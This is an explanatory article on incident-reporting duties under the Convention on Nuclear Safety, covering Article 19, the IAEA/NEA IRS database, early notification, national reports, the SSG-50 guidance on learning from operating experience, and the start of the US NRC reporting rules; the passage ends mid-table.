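# Event reporting duties and peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

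## The Convention and the different reports it depends on

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty about the safe running of nuclear power plants. Its members accept general obligations, which include maintaining a safety regulator with real authority and seeing that plants report significant incidents to it. Before each review meeting, normally every three years, every member writes a report on how it meets these obligations, and the other members examine it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, convened the conference in Vienna that adopted the treaty on 17 June 1994, and the treaty entered into force on 24 October 1996. The preamble, as printed in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), uses the phrase "incentive Convention". In practice, this means the treaty relies on shared interest and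 mutual examination and attaches no penalties.

### Origin, scope and membership

The Convention grew out of the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. In September 1986, the IAEA's General Conference adopted one convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance to states that suffer them. Both remain in force, but they cover what states owe each other once an accident is under way, not how a state should oversee its plants beforehand. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), experts from governments, regulators and the IAEA drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety at a series of meetings between 1992 and 1994, and took its obligations largely from safety principles that the IAEA had published in 1993.

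Article 2 limits the Convention to land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste facilities on the same site that directly serve them. The Convention does not cover research, naval or military reactors, or free-standing fuel factories. A plant leaves the Convention's scope once the operator has permanently removed and safely stored the fuel and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme.

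Any state may join the Convention, whether or not it belongs to the IAEA, and so may a regional organisation with powers in the field. Members are called "Contracting Parties", or parties for short. The parties' *Summary Report* (2026) recorded 98 of them in April 2026: 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Only 37 had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down, and three of those (Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye) were building their first. Six more states had signed without ratifying: Algeria, Israel, Monaco, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Sudan.

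Most parties, 61 of the 98, have no nuclear plant. The drafters ensured that most of the initial parties would have reactors by requiring 22 ratifications before the treaty could enter into force, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had achieved criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. Parties without plants have lighter duties. Their reports can be short and deal mainly with their nuclear legislation, their regulator and their preparations for an emergency, which may well begin at a plant in a neighbouring country.

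### Who does what

The preamble places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state that has jurisdiction over a plant. Article 9 requires the state to ensure that prime responsibility for each plant rests with the licence holder, the organisation licensed to run it. The regulator is a national body with legal authority to license and oversee plants. The Convention requires national law to provide for inspection and for enforcement, up to the suspension or revocation of a licence. It also requires an effective separation between the regulator and anyone whose job is to promote nuclear power. These enforcement powers exist only within each state, and nobody has a comparable power over the state's government.

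The IAEA provides the Convention's secretariat. Article 28 limits that role to convening, preparing and servicing the parties' meetings and passing on information. The parties can ask for other services to support their meetings, but only by consensus. No article lets the IAEA inspect a plant, grade a national report or declare a party in breach. IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, but they do so under separate agreements.

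What limited judgement there is comes from the other parties. Each party has a right to a reasonable opportunity to discuss every other party's report and to seek clarification of it. If two parties disagree about what the Convention means, Article 29 requires only that they consult at a meeting.

### Four reports that are easy to confuse

The word "report" turns up everywhere in nuclear safety. Four different documents matter here, and they differ in almost every practical respect.

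| Report | From whom, to whom | How soon | Compulsory? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event report to the regulator | Licence holder to its national regulator | National rules set the deadline; the Convention asks only that it be timely | Yes | National law decides |
| Event report through the IRS | A country's IRS co-ordinator to other participating countries | A preliminary report within one month if the matter is time-sensitive, a full report later | No | Authorised users in the nuclear field |
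| Accident notification | The state where the accident happens to the IAEA and to states that it may affect | "Forthwith" | Yes, if a release may cross a border and matter to another state's safety; otherwise voluntary | Governments and international organisations, which may use the details freely unless the sender gives them in confidence |
| National report | Each party to all the others | Seven and a half months before each review meeting | Yes | All parties; the public after the meeting, unless the party objects |

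**The event report to the regulator** provides the information for much of the other reporting. The licence holder submits it when something goes wrong at a plant, or nearly does. The Convention calls this an "incident". The IAEA's safety standards use "event", which includes near misses and anything else unintended whose actual or potential consequences for safety are not negligible. Article 19 obliges each state to ensure that licence holders report incidents significant to safety, but it sets no deadline or form, so these depend on national rules and differ between countries. In the United States, eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, a section of the federal regulations, gives plants licensed under one part of the nuclear code 60 days from the discovery of an event to submit a written report. Each state also decides whether reports are confidential. The American regulator, the Nuclear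 Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes event notifications online almost every working day, as the NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2024* (2024) illustrate. The Convention does not require states to do this, and Article 27 expressly leaves national secrecy law unchanged.

**The event report through the IRS** shares the lessons of an event with other countries. The IRS, or International Reporting System for Operating Experience, is a database that the IAEA runs jointly with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a largely self-governing agency within the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). It predates the Convention. According to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), the NEA set it up in 1978, OECD countries formally approved it in 1981, and the IAEA opened it to all its own members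 with nuclear power programmes in 1983. The Convention did not create a competing system. Article 19 directs states to use "existing mechanisms" for sharing important experience, and the IRS is the obvious one.

Each participating country names a co-ordinator, who decides whether an event is of enough international interest to report. A full IRS report describes the event, assesses its safety consequences, gives the root cause if known, and sets out the corrective actions and lessons. The criteria for sending one have been broad from the start. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, the non-binding text behind the original scheme, listed releases of radioactivity and failures of safety systems, but also near misses and series of individually minor incidents. It recommended a short report within a month and a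 detailed one, normally within three months. The IAEA and NEA have since revised the working rules, most recently in the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022), so these deadlines are best treated as historical. If an event that seemed to qualify came to light by another route, the NEA's staff could only approach the country and ask about it.

By 2020 this voluntary system's database held more than 4,300 reports and was growing by about 80 a year. With 35 countries then taking part, that is a little over two reports per country per year, which is clearly a selection and not a census. The NEA and IAEA's chart shows a peak of 231 reports in 1985 and only 77 in 2018. The two agencies warn that the counts have no statistical bearing on how safe plants are, so the fall is not evidence of a safety trend. A country that sends few reports may have had few events or may just have an unenthusiastic co-ordinator.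 In the same document, the agencies observe that countries were still reporting events in 2015–2017 that resembled ones from earlier years, and suggest that plants had not always put the earlier lessons into effect.

Outsiders cannot look any of this up, because users need a password. *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, by Bilic Zabric and Zahradka, describes the intended readers as industry professionals at regulators, utilities, plants, vendors and research institutes. The justification is that engineers and regulators will be more open about their own mistakes if the press cannot read what they report. The co-ordinators also meet to discuss events. At the session that the NEA hosted near Paris in autumn 2025, national representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). The system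 had grown slightly by then. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* counts 37 participating countries in 2022 and lists separate databases for research reactors and fuel facilities, which the Convention does not cover.

**The accident notification** falls under a different treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The duty to notify applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's radiological safety. The notifying state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be physically affected what has happened, when, and where. It must then promptly supply information to help them limit the harm, including the likely cause, the composition and height of the release, the weather forecast, monitoring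 results and any off-site protective measures it has taken. The IAEA passes the alert on to other states and relevant international organisations. Every party must keep a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

The Early Notification Convention covers more facilities and activities than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, including any nuclear reactor "wherever located", waste facilities, transport and radioactive power sources in space. But its threshold for mandatory notification is very high. If a plant lost every backup to its cooling system but recovered before a release occurred or became likely, its government would have no duty under this treaty to notify anybody. Article 3 lets states choose whether to notify in lesser cases. Unlike the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty allows either side of a dispute to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after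 a year of failed negotiation, unless a state opted out of those procedures on joining. The NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* page lists 136 parties, including the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization.

**The national report** is the one required by the Convention on Nuclear Safety itself. Under Article 5, each party must submit a report before every review meeting on the measures it has taken to implement each of its obligations. The regulator normally writes it, with contributions from the licence holders. It covers nearly the entire national safety programme, including legislation, staffing, siting, design, emergency plans, and the arrangements for reporting and learning from events. The deadline for the April 2026 meeting was 1 September 2025. The debates about the reports are confidential, but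 since the 2017 review meeting the IAEA has posted each report on its public website after the relevant meeting unless the party concerned objects.

### What a review meeting looks at

This arrangement has no provision for forwarding event reports to the people who examine the national reports. At review meetings, they examine a country's system for handling events and do not investigate the events themselves.

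Suppose that an emergency diesel generator, which powers the safety systems when the grid fails, refuses to start during a routine test. The licence holder reports this to the regulator. The country's co-ordinator may decide that other plants could learn from it and send a report to the IRS, where defects in diesel generators are a familiar subject. No radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, so the state has nothing to notify under the 1986 treaty. The state's national report, written two years later, may not mention the generator. It should, however, explain which events plants have to report, who analyses them, and how the regulator checks that plants act on the findings, which are the things the other parties ask about. A party can describe a particular event as an illustration, and its peers can ask about one, but no procedure lets them demand the logbooks or interview the operators.

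The results of the April 2026 meeting fit this description. The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety singled out five issues as common to many countries: ageing workforces, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in safety work, emergency planning under extraordinary circumstances and fragile supply chains. All of these are conditions under which plants and regulators operate, rather than events at a plant. The case that came closest to an exception was a plant that one party had lost control of through armed conflict, but even that party described the matter in the Convention's terms, telling the others that it could only partially fulfil its obligations.

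The Convention has 98 parties and the IRS had 37 participating countries at the last count, so about sixty of the parties entitled to question a national report take no part in the IRS, which holds the detailed event reports. Iran, conversely, shares events through the IRS but was not a party to the Convention in April 2026. A party's examiners therefore depend heavily on what it chooses to tell them about its own record. They can notice that a reporting rule is missing or badly designed, but it is much harder for them to see from Vienna whether plants obey a well-designed one.

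## What Article 19 obliges states to do about events

Article 19 of the Convention lists eight things that a state must ensure while a nuclear plant operates, from approved maintenance procedures to the handling of spent fuel. Two of them concern events. Item (vi) covers reporting to the regulator, and item (vii) covers learning from experience and sharing the lessons.

The treaty deliberately contains little detail. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, who was secretary to the group of experts that drafted it, recalls in a 1994 article that the experts who did the first preparatory work wanted general principles and procedures and preferred to leave out technical detail. The article is reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

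### Reporting an incident to the regulator

In the text the IAEA published in July 1994, Article 19(vi) requires licence holders to report "incidents significant to safety" to the regulator "in a timely manner". The Convention defines only three terms (nuclear installation, regulatory body and licence), so it doesn't define "incident", "significant" or "timely".

"Incident" probably covers both accidents and lesser occurrences, since item (iv) of the same article uses the word "accidents" to refer to accidents alone. An incident can be significant to safety without causing harm, such as when a backup pump would have failed on demand but nobody needed it and no radiation escaped.

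It is less clear whether Article 19 covers near misses. The *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 2025), which the parties adopted, suggest that national reports describe the criteria for reporting "incidents significant to safety and other events such as near misses and accidents". This wording is weak evidence either way, because a literal reading that excludes near misses from the treaty's phrase "incidents significant to safety" would also exclude accidents, which cannot be right. Under the guidelines, the Convention's text prevails wherever a suggestion might seem to extend a state's obligations. In practice, each state sets its own reporting threshold.

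"Timely" is looser than the "forthwith" of the 1986 notification treaty. It is best read in light of the purpose of reporting. A regulator has to learn of a disabled cooling system soon enough to decide whether the plant may keep running, but it can wait some weeks for a full analysis of the cause. On that reading, a national rule that gave plants a year to report any event would not meet the requirement. The word is too imprecise to determine whether the right period is an hour or a day.

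The duty to report falls on the "holder of the relevant licence". Jankowitsch-Prevor explains that the drafters avoided the word "operator" because in some countries it means an individual. The organisation is therefore responsible for the report, whoever on the site noticed the fault. It must report to the regulator, so a call to the police or the energy ministry would not meet the duty. Item (vi) does not oblige anyone to tell another country.

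### Learning from experience and sharing it

Item (vii) calls for programmes that collect and analyse "operating experience", for action on the results, and for the sharing of "important experience" through "existing mechanisms". Operating experience includes more than incidents. For example, it includes pipes at several plants wearing out faster than their designers expected, even if none has burst.

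The item does not identify who should run these programmes. The IAEA guidelines assume that both the licence holders and the regulator will. They suggest that a state describe how its plants use lessons from their own history, from other domestic plants and from plants abroad, and how they apply the conclusions to equipment, training courses and simulators. They also suggest describing the regulator's own programme separately. The guidelines are not binding, but this approach fits the treaty's wording better than having a single central office that only keeps records.

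"Acted upon" is the most demanding phrase in the item, but it can hardly mean that a plant must adopt every recommendation it receives. Filing a report unread does not meet the requirement, but a plant that studies a valve failure abroad, finds that it has no valves of that type and records this has acted on the conclusion.

The sharing duty is looser. The item does not name the IRS or any other mechanism, and it sets no minimum number of reports, deadline or level of detail. It lists the recipients as international bodies, other operating organisations "and" other regulators, so a country whose plants exchanged information only with other operators, perhaps through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), would meet only part of the duty.

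Article 19 also does not define "important", so the country that has the information makes that judgement. An event's significance at home may differ from its importance to other countries. Other plants may learn little from a serious incident caused by a badly kept logbook. A harmless fault in a relay may matter much more abroad if the manufacturer has sold that relay to forty plants.

### A duty to run a system

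Both items depend on the opening words of Article 19, under which each party "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure that" the listed things happen. Jankowitsch-Prevor classes duties of this kind as a general *obligation de moyens* (duty of means), a French legal term for a duty to make a proper effort without guaranteeing the outcome. Doctors, for example, usually owe their patients competent treatment but not a cure.

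For event reporting, the appropriate steps are a law that requires reports, a regulator able to receive and check them, inspections with some chance of finding an omission, and consequences when one is found. A plant that still conceals a failed pump breaks national law, but that does not necessarily put the state in breach of the Convention. One missing report does not by itself prove that the state failed to take these steps, though a run of missing reports might.

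The wording elsewhere in the Convention supports this reading. Under Article 9, the state "shall ensure" that prime responsibility rests with the licence holder, and "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure" that the licence holder meets that responsibility. A government can guarantee the first by law, but the second depends on how the licence holder behaves. Under Article 5, each party simply "shall submit" a national report, so a party that fails to send one has broken the article, whatever steps it took.

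The drafting history is also consistent with this reading. The experts worked from IAEA safety principles written from a national regulator's point of view. Jankowitsch-Prevor notes that the concepts in these principles did not translate automatically into treaty language, above all where the responsibilities of the operator and the state met, and that a small group of lawyers and technicians had to convert them. Article 19's wording, which leaves reporting to the licence holder and makes the state answerable for the arrangements, looks like a product of that work.

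There is also a practical argument for reading the obligation as a duty to run a reporting system. If every unreported incident put the state in breach, a regulator that uncovered a concealed event would be producing evidence against its own government. If the duty is to run a system, the same discovery counts in the state's favour because it shows that the regulator was checking.

The word "ensure" in Article 19 gives limited support to a stricter reading. An older treaty on protecting nuclear material during transport uses a very similar formula but adds "as far as practicable". Article 19 has no such phrase, which could mean that its drafters expected more than reasonable effort. But they kept the word "appropriate", which gives states much the same discretion.

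Čavoški (2013) makes a fuller argument in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an article on the Fukushima accident of March 2011. She concedes that "appropriate" may look like an unclear and unfortunate word, but argues that two things give it content. The first is the principle of due diligence, as the International Court of Justice described it in its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills*, a case between Argentina and Uruguay. The court held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise public and private operators. The second is the IAEA safety standards, which she treats as the measure of what a careful state would do.

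The two lawyers differ less on due diligence than it first appears, since due diligence is also a standard of effort. They would probably agree about a single hidden pump. The harder case is a state with excellent reporting rules that nobody enforces, and there Čavoški has the stronger argument. Article 7 requires a system of inspection and enforcement, and Article 9 requires steps to see that licence holders meet their responsibilities. A government that never checks whether reports arrive cannot easily claim to have taken appropriate steps. Čavoški acknowledges an objection, drawn from the lawyer Alexandre Kiss, that only specific treaty obligations oblige a state to take preventive measures with due diligence, and that many of the Convention's obligations are not specific. This objection applies less to item (vi) than to most, because item (vi) names who must report, to whom and about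 what.

Čavoški's reliance on the IAEA standards is harder to accept in full. The Convention's preamble describes a commitment to the application of fundamental principles "rather than of detailed safety standards", and adds that international guidelines "can provide guidance". Jankowitsch-Prevor reports that this passage was a compromise between negotiators who wanted to mention the IAEA standards and others who did not. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022), Tonhauser, Wetherall and Thiele describe the standards as legally non-binding and say that the parties first collectively recognised them in 2012, as valuable guidance on how to meet the obligations. Čavoški also records that Russia proposed after Fukushima to write the standards into Article 14, which would have been pointless if they were already binding there. It seems safest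 to conclude that a party whose reporting rules fall well short of the standards should explain why, and that it may have a good reason.

A duty of effort also depends on what a state can do, which matters when a foreign army has taken physical control of a plant from the government.

### The articles that support the reporting duty

Items (vi) and (vii) would achieve little without the legal force of Article 7, which is the basis for the regulator's powers of inspection and enforcement. Without those powers, a plant could treat event reporting as voluntary.

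Article 8 requires the state to give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires the state to keep the regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear power. This separation matters for event reports because classifying incidents takes a lot of judgement, and an official whose department also promotes nuclear power to the public has a reason to prefer that an incident turn out to be minor.

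Under Article 9, the licence holder cannot excuse not reporting an event by saying that the regulator never asked. Jankowitsch-Prevor contrasts the licence holder's "prime" responsibility with the state's "overall" responsibility, which is to take the legislative measures that make the licence holder meet its responsibility.

Article 14 connects events to the technical case for running the plant. The state must ensure that safety assessments continue throughout a plant's life, are updated "in the light of operating experience and significant new safety information", and are reviewed under the regulator's authority. Item (ii) of Article 19 similarly requires the limits within which staff may run the reactor to take account of operational experience and to be revised when necessary. If a type of pump proves less reliable than the designers assumed, the assessment should change, and perhaps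 the operating limits too. Changes in these documents are therefore one way to tell whether lessons from events have been "acted upon".

### Five hard cases

Suppose a shift crew closes the wrong valve, notices within a minute, reopens it and tells nobody, so the company never learns of the near miss and does not report it. The company had to report it only if national rules treat the slip as significant to safety. Even if they do, the state has broken item (vi) only if its arrangements were inadequate, for instance if it never required plants to have an internal reporting procedure, or if its inspectors never compared control-room records with the reports they received. The regulator could establish this if it learned of the slip. The other parties almost certainly could not, though they might notice an indirect sign in the country's national report. The IAEA guidelines suggest that national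 reports give three years of statistics on reported incidents, and a country with a dozen reactors and no reported incidents should expect questions.

A plant that promptly reports an event to its national regulator satisfies item (vi), even if no other country hears of it. Sharing with other countries falls under item (vii), which covers only "important" experience. A state that withholds one event can argue that it offered no lessons, or that national law protects the details as commercial or security information, which Article 27 allows. A state that has run reactors for years and shared nothing has a much weaker case, because item (vii) requires that existing mechanisms "are used". Another party that learned of a withheld event, perhaps from the regulator's website, could raise it at a review meeting but could not obtain a ruling on what "important" means, since Article 29 provides only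 for consultation.

Article 19 does not apply to events at research reactors, however serious, because the Convention does not cover those reactors. The exclusion was deliberate. According to Jankowitsch-Prevor, a group of mainly European countries with few or no nuclear power plants wanted the treaty to cover all civil nuclear facilities, and some of them wanted mandatory IAEA safety controls. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted it to cover only power plants, and largely got their way. The negotiators thought research reactors posed different problems, of a more national kind, and left them to later instruments. An IAEA code of conduct followed, but it does not bind states. The reporting guidelines invite parties to cover other civilian reactors in their national reports. A foreign delegation may therefore ask about an event at a research reactor, but only the home regulator can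 find a violation, and it does so under national law.

Whether a cyber-attack on a power plant must be reported depends more on its effect than its cause, because item (vi) does not distinguish between sabotage, bad weather and worn-out parts. If the attackers disable a safety system, the licence holder has an incident to report. Telling only an intelligence service or a national cybersecurity office would not satisfy the text unless that office also licenses or regulates the plant. If the attackers only steal the canteen's accounts, the licence holder has nothing to report under the Convention. The duty is less clear when an intruder reaches the control network but changes nothing. This probably counts as an incident to report, because the plant has turned out to be easier to interfere with than its safety analysis assumed, but a state could plausibly argue that it does not.

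Article 27 protects information about national security and the physical protection of plants, so a government could withhold most of the details that would help others learn from such an attack. It would still have to show that it has a domestic channel for reporting the safety consequences, but again, only the regulator is likely to know whether the plant used it.

A state that collects and analyses its operating experience but ignores the findings comes closest to a plain breach. The failure is in the programme itself, and a system that only produces reports is hard to reconcile with the words "acted upon". Article 14 supports the same reading. A government could defend a reasoned decision to reject a particular recommendation or to phase in an expensive change, but not a consistent failure to act.

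Japan before Fukushima is the nearest real example, although the knowledge that went unused there came mostly from studies of earthquakes and tsunamis rather than from events at plants. Čavoški recounts that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had concluded that the reactors should be able to withstand a tsunami of more than 15 metres, but kept defences designed for 5.7 metres. NISA, the regulator at the time, received TEPCO's tsunami evaluations in September 2009 and March 2011 and gave no specific instructions. It also agreed to postpone further earthquake checks until 2016. Čavoški concludes that Japan breached its duty of due diligence under the Convention, but she bases this mainly on the articles about the regulator, siting, design and emergencies, not on items (vi) and (vii).

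Any party could have made the same accusation. When Čavoški wrote, nearly two years after the accident, no state had raised Japan's international responsibility for the damage. She suggests reasons including the lack of precedents, civil compensation schemes and a tacit solidarity among countries that rely on nuclear power, since any of them might one day be accused. The harshest official verdict came from a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, which called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

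## What the IAEA standards require of an event reporting and feedback programme

Article 19 requires states to have event reporting and learning programmes, but it gives engineers and inspectors little of the detail they would need to build them. The IAEA's safety standards supply most of that detail, including which events a plant should report, what a report should contain, and what the plant and the regulator should do next.

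### Legal force

The IAEA's statute authorises it to adopt safety standards, which bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise a standard binds a plant only if the state has put it into national law or the regulator has put it into the plant's licence. Many states have done so, according to the foreword to the IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018), the safety guide that matters most here.

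The standards have three levels. The top level is a short set of fundamental principles, followed by the Safety Requirements, which use "shall", and then the Safety Guides, which use "should". The standards have no legal force of their own. A state that claims to meet a standard must do what its "shall" sentences say, but nothing in the standard obliges the state to make that claim. "Should" is less strict, because a guide recommends its measures "or equivalent alternative measures", so a regulator can follow the guide with a different method if it works as well.

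One potentially misleading sentence in the standards' standing introduction describes international conventions as containing requirements similar to those in the standards and making "them binding on contracting parties". The better reading is that each convention binds its parties to its own requirements, which resemble those in the standards, and not to the standards themselves. A stronger reading is hard to reconcile with the Convention's preamble, which expresses a preference for fundamental principles over detailed standards.

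The standards still give content to Article 19, because they are the obvious place to look for what "timely" and "acted upon" mean. States also helped write them. Every IAEA member may nominate experts to the committees that review drafts and may comment on the drafts directly, so a government that later calls a standard unreasonable can expect to be asked why it did not object. The IAEA describes the standards as a tool parties can use to assess their own performance under the conventions, and other parties can use them to assess that performance when they read a national report. If a plant built to earlier rules cannot fully meet a requirement, the standards leave it to the state to decide how the requirement applies.

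### The requirements behind the guide

Two Safety Requirements carry most of the weight, one for the licence holder and one for the regulator.

Requirement 24 of SSR-2/2 (Rev. 1), the standard on running nuclear power plants, requires the licence holder ("operating organization" in the standards) to establish an operating experience programme to learn from events at the plant. The paragraphs beneath it also require the licence holder to obtain and evaluate experience from other nuclear installations, investigate events according to their actual or potential significance, and check periodically whether the programme works.

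Requirement 15 of GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), the standard on governments and regulators, obliges the regulator to arrange for analysis that identifies lessons from operating experience and from its own regulatory experience. The analysis must cover experience in other states, and the regulator must ensure that the lessons reach the people who can use them. Under supporting paragraph 3.5A, relevant information and lessons "shall be reported in a timely manner to international knowledge and reporting networks".

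This last sentence goes further than the Convention, under which states need only use existing mechanisms to share important experience. It is also in slight tension with the IRS, which the IAEA describes as voluntary. The two are compatible only because the requirement does not name a network and the word "relevant" lets each country choose which of its events to report. In the early IRS, the participating countries expected at least one report per reactor per year. Later, they submitted about 80 reports a year from more than 400 reactors worldwide, or roughly one per reactor every five years.

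The 2018 guide, SSG-50, explains how to meet both requirements. It replaced a 2006 guide, which had replaced one from 1989 on reporting "unusual events", and the scope has grown each time. SSG-50 covers a plant's whole life, from design to decommissioning. It applies to research reactors, enrichment plants and fuel factories as well as power plants, so its scope is much wider than the Convention's. The effort should match the risk, which the standards call a "graded approach". For example, a small research reactor does not need the same kind of department as a site with six power reactors.

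SSG-50 does not cover emergency notification, which has its own treaty and safety standard. It also excludes experience of nuclear security, mainly because that information may be subject to confidentiality rules. The IAEA's definition of an event includes "deliberate action on the part of others", so sabotage that disables a pump is an event, and the guide's advice applies to the disabled pump. How the saboteur got in is a security matter, on which the guide says only that many of its recommendations would be relevant.

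### Identifying and reporting events

Inside the plant, the licence holder should collect reports of low-level events, near misses, equipment problems, safety concerns, misleading procedures, inconsistent documents and situations in which somebody is likely to make a mistake. It should also collect reports of counterfeit parts that could create a substantial hazard. Everyone on the site, including contractors where relevant, should be able to file a report, anonymously if they wish.

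People will not report their own mistakes if they are punished for it. SSG-50 therefore recommends that managers foster a "just culture", in which they do not punish staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Managers should also tell people what came of their reports, since a worker who hears nothing back has little reason to report again. The protection from punishment covers individuals, and the guide does not recommend that the regulator treat a company more leniently for reporting promptly. A licence holder therefore has to report to the same body that can suspend its licence, with no promise of leniency.

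The regulator's job at this stage is to decide which events it must hear about. An appendix to SSG-50 sets out twelve types as a minimum. They include:

- a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require, or operation outside those limits;
- serious degradation of the plant, including its main safety barriers;
- manual or automatic operation of a protection system;
- a single cause that greatly reduces the ability of a safety system to work;
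- radioactive releases, or doses to staff, above the authorised limits;
- a fire, toxic release or natural event that threatens the plant or seriously hampers its staff;
- a defect in design, manufacture or analysis that led, or could have led, to a condition nobody had analysed;
- the death or serious injury of anyone working at the plant.

The list helps clarify whether a state must require reports of near misses, which the Convention's text leaves open. Under SSG-50, plants should record all near misses internally. The regulator's minimum list, however, consists mostly of actual events at the plant, and it covers a near miss only if that near miss meets one of the criteria, for example by triggering a protection system. Elsewhere, the guide provides that the regulator may consider near misses "as appropriate" when looking for patterns. A state that required reports of the twelve types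 and left other near misses to the plants' internal systems would be following the guide.

The appendix describes four kinds of event report. The licence holder sends the regulator a preliminary report soon after an event that challenges or could challenge safety. This report identifies the plant and its present condition, outlines what happened, gives any radiation exposure or release, and offers a first assessment of how serious the event was or could have been. A short written confirmation may follow. After investigating, the licence holder sends a main report, which gives the full sequence of events, the direct and root causes, the safety significance, the corrective actions and the lessons. It sends a follow-up report if new facts emerge. It also sends periodic reports on matters such as trends in events too minor to report individually.

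The appendix gives no deadline in hours or days for any of these reports. The regulator sets the time limits, and the guide recommends only that the main report arrive as soon as practicable within them. The standards therefore don't quantify the Convention's "timely", but they do establish that the preliminary and main reports need separate deadlines.

### Screening and investigation

A plant with a healthy reporting system will collect far more reports than it can investigate, so SSG-50 recommends that a team with mixed expertise, including people who understand human and organisational factors, sort them using written criteria for significance. The team should judge an event by what could have happened as well as by what did.

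The team also screens reports from other plants. It should not dismiss a foreign event solely because the reactor designs differ, since the cause may be something both plants share, such as how they schedule maintenance. If the team decides that a significant event elsewhere does not apply, it should record why. The plant could show this record as evidence to an inspector who asks whether it has "acted upon" experience from abroad.

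The regulator screens fewer reports, and for a different purpose. It confirms the licence holder's view of how significant the event was, checks that the report is accurate, complete and on time, and considers whether the plant clearly needs to take further action immediately. It also screens reports from other countries.

The depth of investigation follows the same grading. For an event with severe actual or potential consequences, the guide recommends a formal root cause analysis. At least one team member should have formal training and recent practice in the method. For a moderate event, finding and correcting the apparent cause is enough. When management may have contributed to a significant event, the team needs enough independence from the managers in charge to report it. Investigators should aim to prevent further events and should not assign blame or liability.

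Root cause analysis includes two checks that plants can easily skip. Suppose a backup generator failed because of a faulty relay. In the "extent of condition" check, the plant finds out whether its other generators contain the same relay. In the "extent of cause" check, it looks for other equipment affected by whatever made the relay faulty. If the relay was faulty because the purchasing department accepted parts without testing them, pumps and valves that contain no relay may have the same problem.

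The regulator sets the requirements for the licence holder's investigations and should have procedures for its own, including inspections in response to an event. The guide gives the regulator reasons besides severity to require an investigation: the cause is new, the event has happened before or probably will again, or other plants could learn from it.

### Trends and corrective action

Some problems become visible only when many events are examined together. If nine valves stick in a year, for example, that suggests a problem with the lubricant, the supplier or the training, not just a series of routine repairs. SSG-50 asks the licence holder to code each event by the equipment affected, the cause and the consequences, so that staff can search the database for patterns, and to send managers regular trend reports, for example monthly or quarterly. It specifically mentions small changes over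 a long period, which people tend to get used to. The regulator should carry out the same kind of analysis across all the plants it oversees, where it has the advantage of seeing every licence holder's reports.

Under SSR-2/2, the responsible managers "shall take appropriate corrective actions in due time", and the licence holder has to rank the actions, schedule them and check that they worked. The guide adds recommendations that seem to come from experience of how such lists go wrong. The manager who has to carry out an action should help to draw it up, and only senior management should be able to postpone or cancel a major action. If a permanent repair will take a long time, the plant should consider what it needs to do in the meantime. Managers should also periodically assess all the major unfinished actions together, because delays that look tolerable individually can add up to an unacceptable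 risk.

The regulator can require further action if it finds the licence holder's plan too weak, and it should monitor the actions that matter most for safety. Under GSR Part 1 and the guide, the regulator should also close any gap that an event reveals in the regulations or the inspection programme.

### Sharing lessons and checking the programme

Within the plant, lessons should reach people when they need them, such as in the briefing before a job. The licence holder should also pass relevant experience to other operators and to the designers and manufacturers of its equipment. The regulator should have procedures for sharing domestic experience with other countries through the IRS, working groups and direct contact with their regulators. SSG-50 notes that law and commercial interests may restrict what the licence holder and regulator can share, and says the regulator should take care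 not to jeopardise an ongoing investigation.

The last step is to check whether the programme works. SSR-2/2 requires this evaluation periodically, and the guide suggests self-assessment, comparison with other plants and independent peer review. The regulator should inspect the licence holder's programme and have outsiders review its own. SSG-50 calls for performance indicators that measure results as well as process, but it does not specify which ones. Choosing them is difficult. For example, the number of internal reports may fall because the plant has become safer or because its staff have stopped reporting, and the count alone does not show which.

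The IAEA offers two review services that cover operating experience programmes. PROSPER examines only these programmes, while the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines them as one part of a plant's operations. According to the IAEA's *New Publication Provides Guidance on Operating Experience Programmes to Improve Safety*, both go only where a state has asked for them. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) counts 227 OSART missions and 167 follow-up visits in more than 40 years, or between five and six new missions a year worldwide. A plant could run for decades without one. For most plants, most of the time, the national regulator is the only outside body with the power to check that the programme operates in practice.

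### The American version

The United States shows what the general scheme looks like once a regulator has filled in the numbers. Two sections of the federal nuclear code matter. Section 50.72 covers immediate notification, normally by telephone to the NRC's operations centre, and section 50.73 covers the written report. As the rules stood in 2024, the main deadlines were these:

| Deadline | Examples of what triggers it |
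|---|---|
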